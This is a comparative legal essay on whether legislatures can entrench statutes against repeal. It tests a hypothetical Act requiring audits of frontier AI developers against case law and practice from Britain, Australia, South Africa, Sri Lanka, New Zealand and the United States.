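Implied repeal would probably work too. A duty on AI developers to undergo audits regulates companies, and hardly conditions the relationship between citizen and state in the way Laws described. Protecting the public from grave danger would probably not make the statute constitutional, since laws on aviation and nuclear power do the same and are not generally counted as constitutional statutes. An exemption for defence contractors could therefore override section 1 without mentioning it.

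As of late 2026, the UK appears to have no frontier AI statute to protect from repeal. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The government set up its AI Security Institute, which tests those models, inside a department and without a statute of its own, so ministers could cut back its work or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

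## What happened when other parliaments were bound by special procedures?

Courts in Australia, South Africa and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) have refused to give effect to laws because the legislature skipped a special procedure, which no UK court has done. Supporters of entrenchment cite these cases as evidence that Westminster could bind itself too. But in each case the procedure was binding because it came from a law that ranked above ordinary statutes, or from the document that had set up the legislature. The example Act would have no such basis. New Zealand is closer to the British position. Its parliament has followed an entrenching clause in an ordinary statute since 1956, and in 2022 it voted to add another to protect a policy but soon reversed the decision.

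### Queensland's judges and the Dog Act

A law's importance does not by itself protect it from repeal. Queensland's Constitution Act 1867 gave Supreme Court judges tenure during good behaviour, which in practice meant for life. In 1916 the state's parliament set up an industrial court by ordinary statute. Its judges served for seven years, and the government could also appoint its president to the Supreme Court. Thomas McCawley received both posts in 1917. Two objectors challenged his right to sit, arguing that the 1867 Act was fundamental law and that a statute could not change it merely by being inconsistent with it. Queensland's Supreme Court ruled against him, and the High Court of Australia agreed by four votes to three.

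The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from the British Empire, reversed that decision in *McCawley v The King* (1920). Lord Birkenhead distinguished "controlled" constitutions, which prescribe a special method for their own amendment, from "uncontrolled" ones, which a legislature can change like any other law. Queensland's was uncontrolled, so the 1916 statute prevailed over it. The 1867 Act did require a two-thirds vote of both houses to change the make-up of the upper house. Birkenhead treated that section as an isolated exception, which suggested that the legislature knew how to require more than a bare majority and had not done so for the rules on judges.

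The objectors also argued that only an Act that plainly referred to the constitution could alter it. Birkenhead replied that such a constitution would be unique in history, but British judges now give constitutional statutes much the same protection. His main conclusion has lasted, and according to AUSPUBLAW's *Dancing with Dicey* (2018), all Australian state constitutional law still starts from the proposition that state constitutions are flexible.

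### New South Wales and the Colonial Laws Validity Act

The UK Parliament passed the Colonial Laws Validity Act in 1865 to settle doubts about what colonial legislatures could do. Section 5 gave each representative legislature full power to make laws about its own "constitution, powers, and procedure", provided it passed them in whatever "manner and form" any imperial or colonial law in force required. A colony's own statute could therefore set the procedure, and the imperial Act would make that procedure binding.

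New South Wales used this power in 1929, when its parliament added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. Under that section, a bill to abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council, could not go to the Governor for assent until the voters had approved it. The section applied the same rule to any bill for its own repeal, so it had the double entrenchment that section 3 gives the example Act. Without that second rule, a later parliament might simply have repealed section 7A, as the colony's legislature did in 1857 with an earlier section that required special majorities for changes of this kind.

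By late 1930 the government wanted to repeal section 7A and abolish the Council. Both houses passed a bill for each purpose, but ministers put neither to a referendum. Members of the Council sued and won in the state's Supreme Court that December, in the High Court by three votes to two the following March, and finally with the Privy Council's decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

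Ministers argued that the legislature had no power "to shackle or control its successors". The Privy Council answered that the case depended entirely on section 5. That section granted power subject to a condition, so a bill that did not meet the condition would be void even with royal assent. The judges declined to discuss counsel's many hypothetical cases, so they did not need to decide whether Jennings's theory was right.

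One judge in the Australian High Court, Owen Dixon, suggested that if a similar dispute arose in Britain, the courts might have to ask whether Parliament had used its power "in the manner required for its authentic expression". He left that question for British judges to answer. Saunders and Dziedzic, in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective*, see his remark as a hint of a broader view.

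### Two independent parliaments

The South African case is harder to explain by colonial subordination. The South Africa Act 1909, a British statute that served as the country's constitution, protected the existing voting rights of non-white people in the Cape. Parliament could remove a voter on grounds of race only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. In 1951 the National Party government, which lacked that majority, put Cape voters on separate racial rolls through an ordinary Act passed by the two houses sitting separately.

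By then the Statute of Westminster 1931 had freed the dominions from the Colonial Laws Validity Act and allowed them to repeal British statutes, including the South Africa Act. The government concluded that its parliament was now fully sovereign and could ignore the old procedure. In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) the country's highest court unanimously disagreed. It held that the South Africa Act still defined "Parliament", which for a law of this kind meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority. The act that the houses had passed sitting separately was therefore not law.

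This is close to Jennings's view. Saunders and Dziedzic call the idea of a reconstituted parliament a "convenient exercise in sophistry", which seems a little harsh. A parliament of several hundred people needs some rule to establish when it has acted, and South Africa's rule was in the document that created its parliament. The parliament that passed the example Act would already have such a rule.

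The government then passed an Act that turned members of parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to review the judges' decisions. The judges struck that down too. The government then changed the composition of the Senate to give itself a two-thirds majority. It passed the voting law in 1956, and this time the court upheld it. The special procedure had delayed the law for five years. Section 2 of the example Act would be somewhat harder to defeat in this way because it requires two-thirds in each chamber separately, so extra members in one could not make up for missing votes in the other.

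Ceylon's constitution, an order made by the King in 1946, gave an independent commission the power to appoint judges. Parliament could amend the constitution only if the Speaker certified that two-thirds of all members of the House of Representatives had voted for the change. In 1958, Parliament created bribery tribunals whose members the Governor-General appointed on a minister's advice, but the bill carried no certificate. One of these tribunals sentenced a man named Ranasinghe to prison. Ceylon's Supreme Court declared the conviction void, and the Privy Council agreed in *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (decided in 1964, reported in 1965).

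Lord Pearce held that a legislature, sovereign or not, cannot ignore conditions set by "the instrument which itself regulates its power to make law". In his view, the two-thirds rule did not reduce Parliament's power, because Parliament could always pass an amendment with the required majority. The rule limited only members who fell short of that majority but wanted to act in Parliament's name. This principle strongly supports the case for the example Act.

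But the same judgment explains why the principle may not apply in Britain. English courts take a narrow view of their power to look behind an official copy of an Act, which Pearce attributed to the United Kingdom having "no governing instrument" that prescribes how Parliament makes law. The judges in the Ceylon case also didn't have to examine parliamentary proceedings, because they only had to check whether the original bill bore a certificate. The example Act requires no such certificate. Its drafter could require the Speaker to certify the vote, which would make a breach easier to prove but would not give the Act any higher rank.

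Loveland, who wrote a two-volume study of *McCawley* and *Trethowan*, thinks British constitutional scholars have not understood either case very well. Even on a generous reading, the cases show only that courts will hold a legislature to a procedure that existing law requires. They don't show that a legislature can create such a requirement by passing an ordinary statute that declares itself binding.

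### Section 6 of the Australia Act

The High Court of Australia drew the same distinction in *Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003). Western Australia's Electoral Distribution Act 1947 required any bill amending it to win a majority of all members in each house. In December 2001 the government put forward two bills, one to repeal the Act and the other to replace its scheme of electoral districts. Both won the required majority in the lower house but only a majority of those voting in the upper house. Laurence Marquet, the official who presented bills to the Governor, asked the courts whether he could lawfully present these two.

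The state's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that he could not, and the High Court agreed by five to one. The judges rejected the government's argument that a rule about bills to "amend" the Act did not cover a bill to repeal it. The politician who proposed the original version of the rule in 1903 had called it "almost a formal matter". According to the court's summary, *Attorney-General for the State of Western Australia v Laurence Bernhard Marquet* (2003), the replacement scheme would have reduced the differences in voter numbers between districts. The special majority requirement therefore preserved a less equal electoral map.

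The procedure was binding because of section 6 of the Australia Act 1986, a federal law that replaced the Colonial Laws Validity Act for the states. Under section 6, a state law "respecting the constitution, powers or procedure" of the state's parliament has no force unless it is made in the manner and form that the parliament's own laws require. Because section 6 settled the matter for Western Australia, the judges did not have to decide whether a legislature with general powers can give up some of them. They said Wade had "convincingly demonstrated" that in Britain the answer would depend on which Acts the courts recognise. They added that devolution and Britain's treaty obligations in Europe might now cause difficulties for the traditional British answer, but did not pursue the point.

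Suppose an Australian state parliament passed the example Act, and a later majority of 55 per cent voted to repeal section 1. Section 6 would require a two-thirds vote only if the repeal were a law about parliament's constitution, powers or procedure. The repeal seems unlikely to count as a law about parliament's constitution. In *Marquet*, "constitution" covered the rules for drawing electoral districts, because those rules shape how each house represents the voters. But the court also cited a 1934 case in which three judges held that a law allowing the holder of a particular office to sit in the upper house did not change that house's constitution. A duty on AI developers has much less to do with who sits in parliament than that law did.

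The defender's better argument would rely on the word "powers". Section 2 limits what a bare majority can do, so perhaps a law that breaches it is about parliament's powers. Two mining companies made a related argument in *Mineralogy v Western Australia* (2021), that a statute was about parliament's powers because it enlarged the effect of using them. Justice Stephen Gageler observed at the hearing that parliament was just making a law. Twomey (2021), in *Manner and form mysteries highlighted but unresolved in Mineralogy v WA*, agrees that if every use of legislative power counted, the limits in section 6 would be meaningless. The High Court did not settle what "powers" means in either case.

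A bill to repeal section 2 or section 3 of the example Act would change how parliament makes law, so section 6 might well require a two-thirds majority for it. A bill to repeal section 1 alone would probably need only a simple majority. If it passed, the Act's voting rule would remain entrenched but would no longer protect anything.

State parliaments have nevertheless entrenched ordinary policy. The nearest Australian parallel to section 1 is an entrenched provision in Victoria's Constitution Act against fracking (extracting gas by fracturing rock). Twomey notes that a ruling on "powers" might have shown whether this provision binds a future parliament. Other states have entrenched provisions on local government. Saunders and Dziedzic think that many such clauses go beyond section 6 on any view, and find that no court has finally tested them. Parliaments entrenched almost all of them by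 simple majority.

The example Act has two other potential weaknesses. In Western Australia, a law that limits parliament's general power to legislate may itself need an absolute majority in both houses and a referendum, so the Act might be invalid from the start. Section 6 also covers only laws that parliament makes. If an emergency statute allowed a minister to alter other Acts by order, the minister might suspend the audits without a bill. Twomey expects judges to interpret such a power narrowly to prevent an indirect breach, but no case has decided the point.

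### When a procedure becomes a surrender of power

The *Mineralogy* case also raised the same problem as Hart's Engineers' Union. In 2001 Western Australia made an agreement with the mining companies, and a statute then ratified it. Clause 32 let the parties vary the agreement by consent, but either house of parliament could disallow a change within 12 sitting days. In 2020 parliament altered the agreement's effect by an ordinary Act, without the companies' consent. The companies claimed that clause 32 was a manner-and-form requirement and that the Act was void for breaching it.

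All the judges rejected the claim on the narrow ground that clause 32 governed variations agreed between the parties, not parliament's own lawmaking. Justice Edelman added that a rule requiring the companies' consent might amount to a removal of legislative power, and section 6 does not protect such removals. Twomey argues that voters can count as part of parliament for this purpose because they elect it, but that it is hard to see a mining corporation in the same way.

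By this reasoning, the example Act would fail if it required the consent of a named group of safety researchers, however expert. This form of the objection doesn't apply to a two-thirds vote, which gives no outsider a veto. A threshold so high that the members could never reach it, such as 99 per cent, is a harder problem.

Lord Pearce's answer in *Ranasinghe*, that parliament can always act with the required majority, is persuasive only if the majority is attainable. It was attainable in Ceylon, where the original Bribery Act of 1954 had carried the Speaker's two-thirds certificate four years before the amendment that did not. No obvious threshold separates a procedure from a surrender of power, but a court could reasonably ask whether a legislature with normal party divisions could ever meet the requirement. A two-thirds requirement would usually pass that test, at least where the main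 parties sometimes cooperate.

### New Zealand's electoral law

New Zealand has no written constitution above its statutes and no equivalent of section 6. Section 268 of its Electoral Act 1993 sets a 75 per cent threshold but does not entrench itself. It is therefore a closer parallel to the example Act than any of the court cases, though its legal force is still uncertain.

New Zealand's courts have moved towards enforcing section 268, but no case has required them to do so. In *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General* (2018), the Solicitor-General conceded that an Act passed in breach of the section would have no effect. The Supreme Court said that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability" but left the question for a case in which someone argued against enforcement. Oakley points out that every New Zealand judge who has supported enforcement did so in passing, and that the overseas decisions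 they might follow concerned legislatures under a higher law. A judge would also have to explain why parliamentary privilege did not prevent enforcement.

### The 60 per cent clause on water

Section 268 protects electoral rules, such as the voting age and the length of a parliamentary term, but in 2022 New Zealand's parliament came close to entrenching an economic policy. The Labour government planned to move water services from local councils to four new public bodies, a reform known as Three Waters, and many people feared that privatisation would follow. A working group recommended entrenching public ownership so that removing the protection would require a 75 per cent vote in parliament. Cabinet agreed in April, but other parties did not provide the votes needed to entrench the clause, and the government introduced its bill in June without it.

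The Green Party revived the idea at a threshold that it and Labour could reach without other parties. On 22 November, while the House was sitting under urgency, the Green MP Eugenie Sage proposed that removing the public-ownership provisions should require the support of 60 per cent of MPs or a referendum. Under the House's rules, her amendment itself needed 60 per cent support, and it passed by 74 votes to 43, with about 62 per cent.

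Eight constitutional scholars criticised the lack of debate in an open letter on 28 November. They warned that the clause extended entrenchment from a few constitutional fundamentals to social policy, which could make people take entrenchment less seriously. RNZ reported that one of the eight, Dean Knight, also warned that any government could copy the method with whatever majority it had. The New Zealand Law Society, in its *NZLS statement on the Water Services Entities Bill*, called the clause undemocratic because it tied future governments to "a contestable policy position". Sage told the NZ Herald that her party had long sought such protection openly and had voted against the use of urgency.

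Ministers soon called the clause a mistake, and on 6 December the House removed it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens voting to keep it. In August 2023 the House changed its rules on entrenchment. A select committee must now receive public submissions and report on an entrenchment proposal before the whole House considers it in committee, and the House cannot consider it under urgency.

Oakley argues that the episode confirmed two constitutional conventions, that entrenchment should protect only the working of representative democracy and that a parliamentary threshold should be 75 per cent. She also thinks courts should enforce entrenching clauses only if they serve that democratic purpose. The first convention has some precedent in Parliament's 2016 rejection of a bill to entrench public ownership of Kiwibank, a state-owned bank, largely because members thought entrenchment was for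 key electoral rules. But in April 2022 Cabinet was willing to entrench the water policy at 75 per cent, which counts against her argument. Ministers' later retreat may show that a convention was forming, or only that the clause had become politically damaging.

The example Act would fail both of Oakley's tests because it protects a safety policy and uses a two-thirds threshold. New Zealand's politicians considered a two-thirds threshold in 1956 and thought it too weak for a single-chamber parliament.

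In February 2024 a new coalition government repealed the water reform legislation. By June the Law Society was commenting, in *Local Govt Water Services Prelim Arrangement Bill* (2024), on a replacement bill that provided for councils to deliver water services jointly. The coalition held 68 of the 123 seats, about 55 per cent, which would have been too few to remove the public-ownership provisions if the entrenching clause had survived. ACT, one of the three coalition parties, had warned while in opposition, in *Three Waters entrenchment on dangerous constitutional ground*, that a later parliament might pass such a repeal with a bare majority anyway and leave the courts to decide which law prevailed.

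## Can one US Congress bind the next?

The US Supreme Court has settled that one Congress cannot bind a later one, and all nine justices accepted this in 2012. The Constitution does not state the rule explicitly. Chief Justice John Marshall came close to stating it in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), where he contrasted the Constitution with an ordinary Act, which is "alterable when the legislature shall please to alter it". He stated it more directly in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), and the Court discussed it again at length in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a dispute over government contracts.

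### "Permanent" laws in Ohio and Washington

Lawyers often cite three older cases for the rule, and each supports it less firmly than the usual quotations suggest. In 1834 Ohio chartered the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company and promised not to tax it more heavily than the state's banks. In 1851 the legislature began to tax banks and similar companies like other property owners. The company refused to pay, arguing that earlier statutes were contracts that capped its tax at a few per cent of its dividends or profits, and that the US Constitution forbids a state to impair contracts.

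The company lost in the Supreme Court in *Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company v. Debolt* (1853), but the judges in the majority disagreed about the reasons, so the case has no opinion of the Court. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for himself and one colleague, said that "no one legislature can, by its own act, disarm their successors" of the powers of sovereignty. He made an exception for legislatures whose constitution authorises them to do so, and he thought Ohio's did. The state had made such tax contracts for decades, and its supreme court had upheld one. Taney ruled against the company only because the statutes did not clearly promise what it claimed.

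The best-known American statement of the rule therefore comes from a judge who believed that the legislature in question could bind its successors by contract. Later writers often miss this. For example, *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)*, a 2013 post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, attributes the statement to the whole Court and omits the exception for contracts.

In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court considered a dispute over moving an Ohio county seat. In 1846 the state's legislature provided that Canfield would become the "permanently established" seat of Mahoning County once its citizens gave a plot of land and a $5,000 bond for public buildings. They did so, and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature arranged to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed and Youngstown supplied buildings worth at least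 $100,000. The voters agreed, and Canfield's citizens sued, arguing that the state had broken a contract.

The Court rejected the claim for two reasons. First, the location of a county seat is a matter of public government, on which there can be "no contract and no irrepealable law", and each legislature has the same power over it as the last. Second, even if there was a contract, Ohio had performed it, because it had permanently established the seat when it put it in Canfield and meant it to remain. Similarly, a person who settles in a town intending to stay has a permanent residence there but may still move later.

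Either reason alone would have decided the case. When a judgment rests on two independent grounds, American courts generally treat both as part of the holding, so the first reason has authority as precedent. But the case concerned a state legislature and a contract claim, and Ohio had not set any special procedure for moving the seat.

The Supreme Court considered Congress's own power to bind later Congresses in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). An Act of Congress had dedicated Washington's Rock Creek Park in perpetuity and charged nearby landowners for the increase in their property's value. A later Congress ordered the city to build a fire station in the park. The neighbours argued that they had paid for a park in perpetuity, and that Congress was taking their property without compensation.

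The Court held that they had no such right. It said that the dedication expressed the will of one Congress, which "does not impose itself upon those to follow". It also found that the earlier Congress "did not purport to deprive itself of the power" to change its policy. On that reading, the Court did not need to decide whether Congress could bind its successors, and Posner and Vermeule think the judges avoided the issue by interpreting the statute aggressively. The Court also reasoned that a government would use up its powers by exercising them if everyone who benefited from a government measure had a right to keep the benefit. By that reasoning, an auditor who had hired staff in reliance on section 1 of the example Act would have no right to have that section stay in force.

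### Dorsey and the crack cocaine sentences

The strongest authority is the Supreme Court's *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). A 1986 Act set the same minimum sentence for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. The Fair Sentencing Act of August 2010 raised the threshold for crack to 28 grams. Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams in 2008 and was sentenced in September 2010. He faced at least ten years under the old law because of an earlier drug conviction, but the new law set no minimum for the amount he sold.

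An 1871 statute seemed to decide the matter against him. It provides that repealing a criminal law does not reduce penalties offenders have already incurred "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide". The 2010 Act contained no provision on people who had offended before it took effect.

Dorsey won by five votes to four. The majority held that the Congress of 1871 could not require later Congresses to use express words, because a later Congress can repeal the 1871 statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it by implication. The majority found a clear enough implication in the 2010 Act. Congress had ordered that new sentencing guidelines matching the new minimums be issued within 90 days. If the old minimums still applied alongside those guidelines, a first-time offender with four grams of crack would face about two years in prison, and one with five grams would face five.

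The statement about binding later Congresses was a step towards this result, since Dorsey would have lost if the word "expressly" had bound the Congress of 2010. The Court perhaps did not strictly need the statement, because it had read the 1871 statute loosely since at least 1908 and could have relied on those precedents without explaining them. But the four dissenters agreed with it too. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for them that requirements of this kind are "ineffective", and disagreed with the majority only about whether the 2010 Act was clear enough.

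*Dorsey* reaches the same conclusion about Congress as Lord Justice Maugham reached about the British Parliament in 1934, and it carries more authority. It also rules out most stronger forms of entrenchment, because if Congress cannot require its successors even to use particular words, it can hardly require them to find a two-thirds majority.

### Clauses that demand express words

Congress has nevertheless passed important statutes that require later laws to be explicit when overriding them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, provides that a later law may "supersede or modify" it only by doing so expressly. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA), which limits the burdens government may place on religious practice, is stricter, applying to every later federal statute unless that statute refers to RFRA and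 explicitly excludes it.

Two deportation cases from 1955 show how much protection the 1946 clause provides. Both arose from a conflict with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, which made deportation orders "final". In *Shaughnessy v. Pedreiro*, the government argued that this word ruled out the court review available under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court found that the 1952 Act did not expressly remove the right to review, and preserved it.

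A few weeks later, the clause failed at the Supreme Court in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955). The government wanted to deport Carlos Marcello for a 1938 marijuana conviction. The officer who heard his case worked under officials responsible for investigation and prosecution, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbade. The 1952 Act allowed this arrangement but did not mention the earlier statute. Early drafts had named that statute, but Congress dropped the reference without explanation.

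The Court still held that the 1952 Act "expressly supersedes" the earlier rules on hearings. Congress had used those rules as a model, departed from them at particular points, and called the result the "sole and exclusive procedure" for deportation. The judges accepted that they should not lightly presume an exemption, but refused to require Congress to use "magical passwords" to create one. This generous reading of "expressly" left the clause with little effect once the later Congress's purpose was plain.

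Scalia stated the principle more openly in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), a Supreme Court case about student debt. The government was taking money from James Lockhart's Social Security benefits to recover loans that were more than ten years overdue. The Social Security Act protects benefits from creditors unless another law overrides the protection by express reference. A 1996 Act had made such a reference, so the Court ruled for the government and said it "need not decide" what legal effect the express-reference requirement had.

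At the hearing, Scalia suggested that the later Congress's will prevails if it is clearly expressed, and Lockhart's lawyer replied that the case did not raise the point (Supreme Court, 2005). Scalia still addressed it in a separate opinion, writing that when the plain meaning of a later statute directly conflicts with an earlier one, the later statute governs whether or not it contains the words the earlier one required. No other justice joined him in 2005, but in *Dorsey* the majority quoted the passage and the dissenters relied on it.

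A clause of this type therefore guards only against accidental repeal, by reinforcing the usual presumption against implied repeal. It has no effect once a new law makes the opposite intention clear.

RFRA looks stronger, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court called it "a kind of super statute". In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Court noted that the 2010 health care law contained no explicit exemption from RFRA, so rules made under that law could breach RFRA. But neither case involved a later Act that plainly meant to displace RFRA without naming it. Under the reasoning in *Dorsey*, such an Act would succeed.

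### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The same health care law, the Affordable Care Act, contained a federal clause much closer to section 2 of the example Act. It set up the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The President would nominate the board's 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. If official forecasts showed spending growing faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary then had to carry them out unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. The board's supporters wanted to keep unpopular cuts away from legislators who would be tempted to cancel them.

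Section 3403 of the law declared that neither chamber could consider a bill that would "repeal or otherwise change" the subsection on how Congress was to handle the board's proposals. The ban was part of that subsection, so it also covered its own repeal, as section 3 of the example Act does. The Senate could waive the ban only with the votes of three-fifths of all senators.

The law also offered a special way to end the board's automatic powers. A member of Congress had to introduce a joint resolution, with a prescribed title and text, between 1 January and 1 February 2017. Three-fifths of all members of each chamber had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017. Some opponents of the law called this the only chance Congress would ever have to abolish the board.

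The text did not go that far, because the deadlines applied only to the special resolution, which had a fast route to a vote. The ban on considering other bills was a rule of procedure placed in a statute, and the law acknowledged the constitutional right of either chamber to change such rules at any time. Despite the ban, the House had already passed bills to abolish the board, by 223 votes to 181 in 2012 and by 244 to 154 in 2015.

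Members introduced the special resolution in time in 2017, but neither chamber passed it before the window closed. In November the House passed another ordinary repeal bill, by 307 votes to 111. Congress abolished the board in section 52001 of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, which President Trump signed on 9 February. The Senate had approved that Act by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The special resolution would have needed 261 votes in the 435-member House. By the standard set in 2010, the repeal came six months late and was 21 House votes short, but officials treated it as law.

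The episode is good evidence that a statutory deadline for repeal has no legal force against a later Act. It is weaker evidence about supermajority requirements, because the 71 votes in the Senate would have been enough to waive the ban. The House might also have reached three-fifths in a vote on the board alone, as its 307 votes three months earlier suggest. The 2018 Act was a large budget agreement that many members opposed for other reasons. The board was also easy to abolish because no one had come to depend on it. It had never had a member, and Medicare spending had never grown fast enough to trigger the cuts.

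The same Act loosened limits on federal spending that Congress had set in 2011. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, notes that two earlier Congresses had already relaxed those limits, in 2013 and 2015. He concludes that such measures bind a later Congress only as far as it chooses to treat itself as bound.

### Why the Senate's rules survive an election

The Senate keeps supermajority rules from one Congress to the next. The Constitution lets each chamber "determine the Rules of its Proceedings", so a chamber can adopt or change such a rule alone, unlike a statute. If section 2 of the example Act bound the Senate as a statute, a majority of senators who wanted their ordinary voting rule back would need help from the House and the President. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ballin* (1892) that a chamber's power to make rules is continuous, so using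 it once does not exhaust it.

The whole House of Representatives is elected every two years, and each new House adopts its own rules by majority vote. It can also set most of them aside during its term. In 1995 the House adopted a rule requiring a three-fifths vote to raise income tax rates. Some members challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1997, partly because a simple majority could waive the requirement at any time.

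Only about a third of senators face election at a time, so the Senate regards itself as a continuing body. Its rules provide that they carry over to the next Congress unless senators change them as the rules allow. Under the cloture rule, three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can prevent a final vote, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. The 60-vote requirement resembles section 2 of the example Act, and the two-thirds requirement protects it much as section 3 protects section 2.

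Common Cause, a campaign group, asked a federal court to strike down this arrangement. Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the case in 2012. He found no constitutional text that expressly limits the Senate's power to decide how debate ends, and no workable standard for reviewing such rules in court. Point of Order adds that the decisions against binding a later legislature all concern statutes. Every rule of procedure stops a majority from doing something at a particular moment, so a ban on all such restraints would abolish committees and timetables along with the filibuster.

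Some critics accept the 60-vote rule but object to the extra protection against changing it. The post replies that there is "no coherent middle ground", because a protecting rule that a simple majority can remove protects nothing. Other critics would let the rules bind senators until the next election and then allow a new majority to start again. The post replies that the rule about statutes has nothing to do with elections, since Congress can repeal a law it passed the day before.

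That is correct as a point about legal power, but in practice the Senate has for years had a debate rule that is hard to amend and that a simple majority can still get around. In November 2013 the majority leader, Harry Reid, asked the presiding officer to rule that a simple majority could end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the text of the rule required. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48. This set a new precedent without changing the rule's text, so the two-thirds vote needed to end debate on a rule change did not apply. In April 2017 Republicans used the same method, again by 52 to 48, to extend the change to Supreme Court nominations, and confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day.

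A simple majority could do the same for legislation. It chose not to in 2013 and 2017, probably because senators expect to need the filibuster when they are next in the minority. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, President Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the 60-vote threshold for bills, but their leader, John Thune, declined. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be in place for most legislation.

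### The example Act in Congress

A federal version of the example Act would be subject to the filibuster. Support from 52 per cent of senators would be enough to win the final vote but not to end debate, so the sponsors would probably need 60 votes to pass section 1 at all.

Once in force, section 1 would be as valid as any other federal statute, and the cloture rule would then make it harder to repeal. Opponents would need 60 votes in the Senate to bring a repeal bill to a final vote, and the President could veto the bill. They could not easily use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority, because it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A bill that only ended the duty to undergo audits would probably be excluded.

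The auditor's funding is more vulnerable. If Congress paid for the auditor through annual spending bills, each bill would also need 60 Senate votes to reach a final vote. That would let 41 senators hold up the funding, although they might have to block the rest of the spending bill with it. A drafter who expected this would give the auditor permanent funding, which Congress could remove only by passing a new law.

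Sections 2 and 3 would add almost no protection against repeal. Suppose 55 per cent of each chamber voted to repeal the whole Act, after 60 senators had agreed to end debate, and the President signed the bill. If a developer then stopped its audits and was challenged in court, the court would apply the later statute, as *Dorsey* indicates. It would probably not look at the size of the vote. Since *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), federal courts have accepted the signatures of the two presiding officers as conclusive proof that Congress passed a bill.

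The two sections might have some effect as rules of procedure. A member could object that the repeal bill lacked two-thirds support, and a presiding officer might agree. In the House, a majority could waive the objection in the resolution that set the terms of debate. In the Senate, a majority could overturn the ruling, as it overturned a different ruling in 2013. Section 3 would not prevent either step, because the majority would be deciding how to apply the Act, not amending it. The sponsors could at least force opponents to take that extra vote in public.

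Section 1 should survive even if sections 2 and 3 fail. Courts normally keep the rest of a statute in force if it can operate without the defective part and Congress would still have wanted it, and an audit duty does not depend on a voting rule. The sponsors could help by including a clause that preserves section 1 if the others fail.

They would do better to replace section 2 with a requirement that any later law refer to section 1 expressly. The two cases from 1955 suggest that this would protect the audits from some later laws but not others. If a later Act made a federal agency's approval of an AI model "final", a court would probably hold, as in *Pedreiro*, that the developer still owed an audit. If Congress created a detailed testing programme, modelled on the audits but different from them, and called it the sole and exclusive check on AI models, the audits would probably end, even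 if the new Act never mentioned them.

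## Should legislatures be allowed to bind their successors?

British and American courts apply the rule against binding later legislatures but have rarely justified it. Julian Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, found that the US Supreme Court had invoked the rule several times with no real analysis. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued that scholars had never found a good reason for it either, and that American law should drop it. Their essay drew several replies within two years. Writers on both sides cite an exchange of letters between Thomas Jefferson and James Madison.

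### Jefferson's nineteen-year limit

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* argues that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. Jefferson reasoned that heirs have to pay a man's debts only because the law of their society requires it, and that no such law governs relations between generations, which he compared to independent nations. From French mortality tables he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. By then, most of the people who had agreed to a law would be gone. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

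Jefferson anticipated the objection that the power to repeal a law leaves the next generation as free as if the law had expired. He disagreed because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct every proposal. He concluded that a law that lapses is easier to control than one that must be repealed. His argument goes further than most modern critics of entrenchment want to go, since it would end section 1 of the example Act after 19 years even if the Act had no sections 2 and 3.

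In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison wrote that if ordinary laws expired on a fixed date, most property rights would expire with them, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. He also defended some long-term obligations. The living inherit the improvements that the dead made, so they can fairly inherit the cost. A debt incurred to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people not yet born. But he held that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits.

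His general answer was that people tacitly accept an established law if they do not object to it. He argued that without tacit assent, majority rule itself would collapse, because it rests on an agreement that people now reaching adulthood never made.

Tacit assent is a good defence of ordinary statutes but a poor one of entrenched statutes, because silence suggests consent only when an objection could have had some effect. If 60 per cent of a legislature votes to repeal section 1 and the repeal still fails, a majority has openly objected. Madison's argument about debts is more useful to a supporter of the example Act, since a law that prevents a disaster benefits later generations. But that benefit comes from the audits, and section 2 only stops later legislators from deciding whether the audits are still worth their cost.

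### Six reasons for entrenchment

Posner and Vermeule compare an entrenching statute to a small constitution and give six reasons a sensible legislature might want one. The main reason is that it lets the legislature make commitments outsiders can rely on. A lender might charge a government less interest if a later government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Similarly, an AI auditor might be more willing to hire specialists and build test facilities if it expected the audit duty to last.

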